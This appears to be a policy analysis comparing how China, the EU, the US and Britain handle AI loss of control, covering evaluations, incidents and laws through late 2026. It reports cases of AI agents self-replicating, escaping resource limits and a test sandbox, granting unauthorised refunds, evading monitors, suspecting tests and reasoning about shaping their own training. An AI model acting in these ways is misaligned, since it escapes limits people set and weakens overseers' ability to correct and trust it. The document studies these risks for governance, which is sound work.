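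In 2025 the researchers compared how often prompts designed to break a model's safety rules succeeded when the model was told it was in a monitored evaluation and when it was told it was in unmonitored use. A model that behaves well only when watched would show a gap between the two rates. Most models showed no gap, though some advanced reasoning models showed a moderate one. The test relies on the model believing what it is told, since a model that suspected a test in both conditions would also show no gap.

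In the 2026 tests, Liu and colleagues studied agents that learn from experience. They gave the agents a memory of earlier tasks and the feedback on them, then a new task in sales, customer service, medicine or finance. An agent might find, for example, that refunds had earned good feedback, and start offering refunds that nobody had authorised. In a separate experiment, agents searched for software on the code-sharing site GitHub and found repositories containing malicious code. The researchers recorded how often the agents used the code anyway, then repeated the test with a reminder to be careful.

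| Model | Unsafe answers, no memory | Unsafe answers, with memory | Used malicious code | Used it after a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | 20% | 80% | 93% | 60% |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 15% | 65% | 88% | 87% |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 12.5% | 72.5% | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 10% | 62.5% | 84% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | 0% | 86% | 3% |

The memory figures are averages over the four fields. Memory made every model in the table worse except Claude. The reminder helped the two American models much more than the three Chinese ones. Nationality does not explain the whole pattern, though, because Grok-4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, still used malicious code 70 percent of the time after the reminder.

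The memory test had only 40 cases, and a Google model alone judged which answers were unsafe, so small differences between models mean little. Falling for malicious code is closer to a security weakness than to misalignment, because an outsider planted the code. The memory test is better evidence of misalignment, because the agents learned from their own records, without any attacker, to seek approval at the expense of the people they worked for.

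The researchers left agents for 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite their own configuration files. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and ran 30 attacks on each. The attacks succeeded slightly less often than before on all four, and the success rate for DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 23 to 13 percent. But many of the forum's posts were about security, so the agents may have picked up good habits they would not learn elsewhere.

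### Tests for self-replication

The best-known Chinese experiment on loss of control is a December 2024 study from Fudan University, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, by Pan Xudong and colleagues. They gave two open-weight models tools for running commands on a computer and told the models to replicate themselves. In ten trials each, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced a separate working copy five times and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B nine times. The researchers also set up one case in which a model copied itself before a shutdown and another in which each copy made the next.

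The paper's title overstates what the experiment showed. The researchers had told the models to copy themselves, so the trials measured ability and gave little evidence of any inclination to escape. The model files were already on the machine, so the models did not have to steal anything or get past security. Copying files and starting a program is routine work for a system administrator. The result still mattered in 2024 because many people doubted that models of this size could complete the whole sequence without help. Two years later, with far more capable agents in ordinary use, the ability is no longer surprising.

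In a 2025 experiment, the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether an AI agent would copy itself without a direct order to do so. The agent ran a service on a cluster, a group of linked computers, and had to keep up with demand. Limits on computing resources discouraged some models from copying themselves, but a threat of shutdown could bring the behaviour back even when the instructions prohibited it.

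In the 2026 report, Liu and colleagues described a harsher version, in which an automatic process kept removing copies of the agent's service to save resources. The agent had instructions to keep the service available. It could add copies within its existing group, where the process would remove them again, or set up a separate group that the process could not reach. Liu and colleagues counted only setting up a separate group as a successful escape.

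| Model | Made at least one new copy | Escaped to a separate group | Went beyond three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% | 80% |
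| o4-mini | 100% | 0% | 30% |

Most models tried to save the service, but few found the method that worked. Some repeatedly added copies to the shrinking group. Gemini went far beyond what the task needed, and Liu and colleagues considered its behaviour the most alarming.

Whether this counts as misbehaviour is debatable. A human engineer with the same instructions might also have set up a second group. But the automatic process was removing copies because resources were short, so an agent that moved out of its reach was getting around a limit somebody had set. Version 3.0 of TC260's framework lists similar behaviour as a fault.

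The laboratory defines self-replication as copying the model's weights, its software and its running environment. The agents built on Claude, Gemini and o4-mini cannot have copied the weights, because the weights are on the companies' servers. They could only start more copies of the software that calls the model, and the model's owner could have cut off all of them by closing one account. DeepSeek and Qwen weights are public, so copies of agents built on them could be fully independent. The laboratory reported both kinds of agent in the same table, although copies of the DeepSeek and Qwen agents would be much harder to stop.

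The models in this table also date from 2025 or earlier. The laboratory tested newer models, including GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2, for the other parts of its February 2026 report, but did not publish self-replication results for them in that report. Z.ai and Moonshot have since released GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

### What the companies disclose

None of the four leading Chinese developers of open models is known to have published a test of its own for shutdown resistance or self-replication on a recent model. What they have published differs:

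- DeepSeek put its R1 model through peer review at the journal *Nature* in September 2025, which Tse and colleagues cite as good practice. The safety lesson they take from R1 concerns misuse, since better reasoning makes a model more useful to anyone who gets past its safeguards.
- Alibaba released CValues, a set of Chinese test questions written by experts to assess a model's safety and values. It belongs to the older tradition of testing what a model writes.
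- Z.ai co-wrote the open-weight framework with Concordia AI in November 2026, and opened access to GLM-5.3 in stages, publishing the weights last.
- Moonshot signed neither the Seoul promises nor the first list of Chinese commitments. Most of what outsiders know about Kimi K3 under dangerous conditions comes from the British and American governments.

Several foreign companies publish frontier safety policies, which explain what test results would make them hold a model back. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy, including South Korea's Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese company. The most noticeable absence is Zhipu, which had signed the Seoul commitments. According to CAICT, the signatories agreed to report openly on how they manage risk, set thresholds, and pause development and deployment if the danger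 became too great. The 2026 framework that Z.ai helped write fills part of the gap, but it is addressed to open-weight developers in general and does not commit Z.ai to anything.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, so it cannot grade a company that has published none. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the latest edition of a report card in which outside experts grade companies on many aspects of safety. Zhipu and DeepSeek both received an F overall in the July 2025 edition and a D in the December 2025 edition, when Alibaba, a new entry, received a D-minus. The best overall grade in either edition was a C-plus.

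These grades are good evidence of poor disclosure but weaker evidence of poor safety, because a company that runs shutdown tests and keeps the results private gets much the same grade as one that runs none. Chinese companies also have less reason to publish voluntary policies, because they already have to file safety assessments with the CAC, which outsiders do not see. But those assessments do not cover loss of control, so any private tests for it would be voluntary. I think most of the four companies probably do less of this testing than the leading American companies, though perhaps more than their publications suggest.

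### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

In August 2026 Kimi K3 got out of a test environment during cybersecurity tests in Britain. The Straits Times reports that the environment belonged to the UK's AI Security Institute. The model used a configuration flaw to reach the internet and did no direct harm, according to OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database.

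The flaw was the testers' mistake, and a model in a cybersecurity test is supposed to find weaknesses. The model may not have been told clearly where the exercise ended. Even so, using such a flaw fits TC260's description of a model that gets round safety protections to complete a task. On Apollo Research's scale, this would be a deviation, because the testers could still stop the model.

Kimi K3 was also not the most capable model at such work. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, tested it in a simulated attack on a company network, which it completed in one of ten attempts. Two leading closed models completed it in six and seven. NIST concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if somebody directed it to and gave it access. A joint British and American evaluation found that its safeguards did not block offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi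 K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. These findings are about misuse, but they matter for control because a model good enough to attack networks for a criminal might also do so without being told to. The August escape suggests that this does not require the most capable model.

In October 2026, Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without being prompted to, about how its actions during training would shape future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. Developers correct a model by training it, and training works less well if the model chooses its answers to influence the result. The finding does not show that GLM-5.3 resisted correction in ordinary use.

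No Chinese regulator is known to have responded publicly to either finding. The Straits Times mentioned the Kimi K3 escape in its September article on China's preparations for loss of control, but reported no official reaction. The CAC may have questioned Moonshot in private. China's incident reporting rules probably did not apply, since the escape took place abroad and did no direct harm. TC260 may have had the case in mind five weeks later, when it mentioned models breaking out of test environments in version 3.0. It named no model, so Chinese readers would not learn from the framework that a Chinese model had done this.

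The Straits Times notes that Chinese standards let developers commission third-party assessments and envisage outside bodies and security researchers testing and auditing open models. Companies are not obliged to act on what those researchers find.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The open-weight framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai leaves loss of control out of its list of risks. Tse and colleagues explain that they found no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights increases this risk compared with keeping them private, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. They still adopt the Shanghai framework's red lines, including the one for loss of control, and would suspend the release of a model that crossed any of them.

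Their reasoning about the cause is defensible, because publishing the weights does not make a model more deceptive. It also lets outside researchers examine the model's internal workings, which is one of the better ways to detect deception. Open models can also help after an incident. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyse the July intrusion because the American models were more tightly restricted and less useful, according to The Straits Times.

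The argument is weak on remedies, because a developer cannot withdraw or repair copies of an open model that others have downloaded. In discussing accidents, Tse and colleagues themselves note that flaws in a popular open model, including an ability to evade monitoring, spread to products built on it, whose developers may never install the fix. They also cite research showing that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training.

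Publishing a model's weights also makes escape easier in one respect. A closed model would have to steal its own weights from a guarded server to run outside its developer's control. An agent built on an open model would need only an internet connection and enough computing power, because its weights are already available for download. Running a model as large as Kimi K3 takes expensive hardware, which limits the danger for now. But when Kimi K3 reached the internet during the British tests, its weights were already public, so it would not have had to steal them to run elsewhere.

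For these reasons, developers of open models need to finish their tests before release. Z.ai, citing the danger of misuse, released GLM-5.3 in stages. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model under controlled conditions, then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. It could still have withdrawn the model at either of the first two stages. Tse and colleagues recommend the same sequence for models in the yellow zone, and want developers to disclose whether their monitoring covers a model's full reasoning or only its final answers. The behaviour Apollo reported appeared in the model's reasoning, so checking only the final answers would probably have missed it. Z.ai can try to train the tendency out of a later model, but it cannot correct the copies of GLM-5.3 that other people already run.

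## Comparison with EU, US and UK policy

The European Union and California require the companies that build the most capable AI models to plan for loss of control and to report some incidents. The US federal government and Britain have no such requirements, though their government scientists test models with the companies' consent. TC260's framework describes misaligned behaviour in more detail than US federal guidance does, but no Chinese rule requires developers to look for it.

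### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers many kinds of AI, but its duties on loss of control fall on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the economy or society. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the law, the detailed safety rules were drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would qualify.

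Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The article doesn't mention loss of control. The closest wording is in recital 110, which refers to problems of control relating to alignment with human intent and to models that copy themselves. Recitals are explanatory passages that help courts interpret the law but don't create legal duties.

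Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) names four risks in its safety chapter that every signatory must examine: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Among the possible causes, it lists misalignment with human intent or values first, ahead of deception, self-replication and resistance to a change of goals. Its definition of deception includes a model that notices an evaluation and deliberately underperforms, a behaviour TC260 described fourteen months later.

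A company about to release a model that can administer computer networks must work out how people might lose control of it, run tests that are at least state of the art, and estimate how likely and how severe a loss of control would be. It then compares the model with risk levels it defined in advance. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not release the model until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. The AI Office, the regulator inside the European Commission, receives the full report, including at least five random samples from each relevant test, by the release date.

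The Code's weak point is that companies define the risk levels themselves. They must base the levels on what a model can do and may also consider what it tends to do, so a company could leave out how often its model lies to testers. TC260's grading scheme has a similar gap. The Code partly compensates by generally requiring companies, after release, to give independent evaluators free access to the model's reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Apollo Research found that GLM-5.3's reasoning included thoughts about its own training, so this access matters for detecting misalignment.

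Signatories must also report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their model, which expressly include the model copying out its own weights, within five days of learning that the model was involved. China requires companies to report network incidents sooner, within one to four hours. But signatories must eventually explain which of the model's outputs led to the incident and which safeguards failed, whereas a Chinese company could describe the same event as an ordinary intrusion.

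Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets Article 55 of the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Act also covers foreign companies that offer their models in Europe. A Chinese developer whose model crossed the threshold would therefore have to assess the model's systemic risks for the EU, almost certainly including loss of control, although China requires no such assessment.

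#### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrections and fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

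The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. The office also opened a reporting tool for whistleblowers. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, and how much access they give outside evaluators (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

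OpenAI and Anthropic later received questions about incidents in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the office found insufficient. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, they had to list every case in which a model breached its containment and explain what they had changed since. The Commission calls these events "loss-of-control incidents", whereas TC260 avoided the word 失控 (loss of control) when it described very similar events in version 3.0.

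It is unclear whether the Act applies to models in testing. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin mentions think this exempts testing. Zhang Ying (张颖, 2026), in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, calls the exclusion a structural loophole because the runaway models were in internal testing. Signatories of the Code accept that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but this voluntary commitment cannot extend the Act's scope. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore be able to answer the questions and still contest any fine.

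### US federal policy

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, is mostly about faster innovation, more data centres and American influence abroad. The plan doesn't name loss of control as a risk, but one passage acknowledges that developers poorly understand the inner workings of advanced models. It calls for research into interpretability, AI control and resistance to attack because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. The plan's priorities for government testing are cyberattacks and weapons.

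The plan also called for testing Chinese models for "alignment" with Communist Party talking points, and for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal risk guidance. American officials, like Chinese ones, sometimes use "alignment" to mean conformity to approved content.

US federal testing expanded in 2026. In May, the Commerce Department signed agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June, President Trump issued an executive order on AI security and a national security memorandum, which Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, regards as a more cautious turn. The government then drew up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models but did not publish it, so outsiders could not tell whether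 the reviews covered deception or resistance to shutdown. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked Trump to release the framework.

On 29 September six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The signatories promised layers of internal control, outside audits and board scrutiny. Basu (2026) summed up the safety terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

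The accord had no deadlines until the White House announced them in December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company must set up a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

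None of these commitments mentions misalignment. Each company writes its own standards, and the auditors will arrive up to a month before the standards they would presumably check. There is no deadline for finishing an audit. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding rules.

Congress could go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, describes three major proposals that were pending in early December: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI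 Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act is the most relevant to misalignment. If it had been law in July 2026, Hugging Face could probably have sought damages from OpenAI without proving that anyone had meant to attack it. However, most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

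### California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the clearest American law on loss of control. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

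California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover models used only inside the company, including the risk that such a model evades oversight. Developers must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of their assessments of internal use. These duties address part of what the European exclusion leaves in doubt, because an agent working inside a laboratory may be dangerous before it has any customers. However, Zhang Ying notes that the law's main disclosure duties begin when a company deploys a model.

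Under the reporting duty, developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. That category would not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, because nobody was hurt. A second category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and materially increases catastrophic risk. The July evaluation was meant to measure hacking, so any deception in it might qualify, but OpenAI could argue that the risk of mass casualties had not increased.

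The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law protects employees who report serious dangers but doesn't require an independent audit. Chinese law has no equivalent of even this limited deception category.

### Britain

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute has continued to work on misalignment despite the new name.

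In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests the separate steps of self-replication, such as obtaining computing power, copying weights and staying active on a new machine. Models at the time could complete many of the steps but did not yet pose a credible threat of carrying out the whole sequence. RepliBench is more informative than the 2024 Fudan experiment, in which the model files were already on the computer, because it shows which steps a model still fails.

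In December 2026, the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated environments, recent models evaded an actions-only monitor more often than earlier models had. In 96 percent of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test, which makes good behaviour in such tests weaker evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

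No British law requires a company to let the institute test a model or to follow its advice. Politicians also have no agreed view of the danger on which to base action. A House of Lords Library briefing reports that experts disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk.

### The five questions side by side

The table applies the five questions about standing to each government as of December 2026.

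| | Do policymakers name it? | Do they treat it as present? | Is there a specific remedy? | Does a rule oblige anyone to act? | Does anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | Yes for deception and rule-breaking, not for full escape | Partly | No | No official check known |
| EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though its reach before release is in dispute | Yes, since August 2026 |
| US federal | Barely | Partly | Weak | No | Partly, by agreement |
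| California | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes, for the largest developers | Partly |
| UK | Yes | Yes, as abilities to test now | Mostly research | No | Yes, by agreement |

China's framework explicitly names loss of control. TC260 gives it a governance principle and describes misaligned behaviour among model faults. The EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and the work of the UK AI Security Institute are just as explicit. US federal policy seems barely to name the risk, coming close only in the AI Action Plan's passage on control research. This assessment excludes a senator's draft bill, which is evidence only of that senator's position.

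The policies differ in which aspects of loss of control they treat as already present. TC260 treats deception and unauthorised access as faults of current models but humanity's loss of control as a future risk. British testers likewise measure abilities that models already have. The Commission goes furthest, since it applies the term "loss of control" to events that have happened. California's reporting duty is already in force, but its definition of catastrophic risk concerns disasters that have not yet happened. The US federal Action Plan treats unpredictable models as a current reliability problem, which is only part of the concern about loss of control.

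A remedy is specific if a company could tell whether it had carried it out. The European procedure of testing a model, comparing the result with a threshold and holding back the model is specific by this measure, although companies choose the threshold. China's circuit breakers and one-click controls are also specific, but they work poorly against a model that conceals its aims. California requires companies to publish a plan but lets them decide its technical content. Britain has produced tests and research on monitoring, but developers do not have to use them. The "technical safety controls" in the White House accord have no public definition yet.

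Only the EU and California impose duties aimed at loss of control. Chinese companies have general obligations that a misbehaving model could trigger, such as reporting a damaging network incident. American and British companies have similar ones, so counting these obligations would not change how the jurisdictions rank.

Britain's AI Security Institute can check models because it has the skill and companies let it test them before release. The EU's AI Office has legal powers that Britain lacks but has only begun to use them. It has asked questions, and no fine or recall has become public. In the US, California can punish a false or missing report but relies mainly on what companies disclose. Federal testers depend on agreements with companies, and the auditors under the accord have yet to start. Chinese laboratories test released models, but no Chinese regulator is known to require or commission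 tests for deception or shutdown resistance.

### Comparing like with like

The four Western rows differ too much to represent a single policy, and policy within the United States is also divided. The White House has proposed a national framework that would create no new regulatory bodies and would override state AI laws, according to the summary in AGORA's policy database, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. Depending on its wording, such a law could remove SB 53's duties, whereas the three proposals in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place. People who call Western policy stricter than China's are probably thinking of the EU, while those who call it laxer are probably thinking of the US federal government.

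Comparing different kinds of document is just as misleading. Compared with the AI Act, TC260's framework makes China look negligent because it imposes no duties. It also makes China look more concerned than the EU, because it discusses deception and escape at length while Article 55 mentions neither. Both impressions come from the type of document. A guide can list every danger that seems worth studying, but a law that creates a duty has to specify who must do what, and usually leaves the dangers to later documents.

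China's framework is more comparable to the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in January 2023. Both are voluntary, both came from technical bodies that consulted industry, and regulators can draw on both. Sheehan and Singer make the same comparison. The NIST framework describes a process for organisations, from assigning responsibility to measuring and managing risks. It recommends that staff be able to shut down or override systems that depart from their intended function, and that development stop safely when a system presents unacceptable risks. Although the NIST framework doesn't describe misaligned models, these recommendations would help with them.

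NIST followed this in July 2024 with a companion document on generative AI that lists twelve risks, including weapons information, invented facts, privacy and harmful bias, but not loss of control. Two months later TC260 included loss of control in version 1.0, though in one sentence and with a poor remedy. By September 2026 TC260 had a separate entry on models that deceive evaluators. The Chinese guidance gives misalignment more prominence than its nearest American counterpart does. Timing may explain part of the difference, since TC260 revises its list every year and wrote the latest version after the Hugging Face attack.

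The European Code has a different Chinese counterpart, the chatbot standard GB/T 45654. Both are formally optional, and companies use them to show that they comply with binding laws. This comparison gives the opposite result, because the Code makes loss of control one of four risks that signatories must always assess, while none of the 31 risks in the Chinese standard concerns human control over a model. It is the most informative of the comparisons because a company's compliance staff work through these documents before a release.

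### The case that China gives it more standing

A Chinese official could start by comparing national leaders' statements. Xi has said in Shanghai, Washington and Shenzhen that AI should remain under human control, while Trump has warned against regulation. The framework includes the same demand for human control and was drafted under the guidance of a powerful regulator. In the United States, the most explicit wording comes from one state and from bills that may never pass.

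This argument works well for Washington but poorly for Europe. Two days after TC260 released version 3.0, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing frontier AI models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Pacing would burden developers, and Xi has proposed nothing similar. His phrase is also so broad that repeating it does little to raise the status of misalignment in particular.

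A better argument for the framework is its breadth. TC260 addresses every developer, operator and user of AI, whereas the European duties on systemic risk cover perhaps 15 companies and SB 53's main duties probably cover fewer. An agent built on a modest model can still take permissions that nobody gave it, and a hospital that buys one can find relevant advice in the Chinese framework. The argument for the European approach is that those 15 or so companies include the ones best able to build a model that could escape, so imposing duties on them may prevent more harm than advising thousands. That argument is convincing for full loss of control, but wide guidance is useful against everyday misbehaviour by agents, provided that companies read it.

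The last argument is that a Chinese regulator could add shutdown tests to the assessments that companies must already file before launching a public service, without first persuading a divided legislature. But two years after version 1.0, the state has not used this power to address loss of control. TC260 even dropped its early warning about deception and self-replication when it wrote the chatbot standard.

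### The case that China gives it less standing

The main counterargument is that China doesn't specifically require developers to address misalignment. A company could train a model, discover that it resists shutdown, tell nobody and release it without breaking any rule written for that danger. In the EU, a signatory to the Code of Practice that did this would breach the Code and probably the AI Act. In California, a large developer that ignored its own published plan would risk a penalty.

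The EU and California impose stronger binding duties on AI developers than China does, but the difference is arguably smaller than it looks. The Western duties are new and have many gaps. The AI Office has had its powers for four months, lawyers dispute whether they cover testing, and SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only after somebody has been hurt. Chinese companies also arguably treat guidance as less optional than it looks, because regulators may use it to judge them. Still, a company in the EU or California that contests a weak duty in court has to answer the regulator's questions first, and no Chinese developer is known to have faced comparable ones. China is at no such disadvantage compared with the US federal government or Britain, since neither has binding duties of this kind.

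Leading Chinese developers also publish little about such tests, and the filings that companies send to the CAC stay private. Western governments withhold information too, including the American review framework, and many of the most revealing Western reports came from companies that chose to publish them. But Europe and California require developers to disclose at least a summary of how they manage severe risks, and China has no similar rule. Outsiders therefore know far more about misbehaving American models, which may make Chinese models look safer than they are.

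China could gain the most for the least effort from independent checking. The Shanghai AI Laboratory already has the skills, but it needs a developer's permission to examine a model in training. Western checks are not fully independent either, since the British institute also depends on consent, and under the White House accord companies will choose and presumably pay their own auditors. However, British and American government testers have obtained early access to leading models, while no Chinese regulator is known to have requested such access to test for loss of control.
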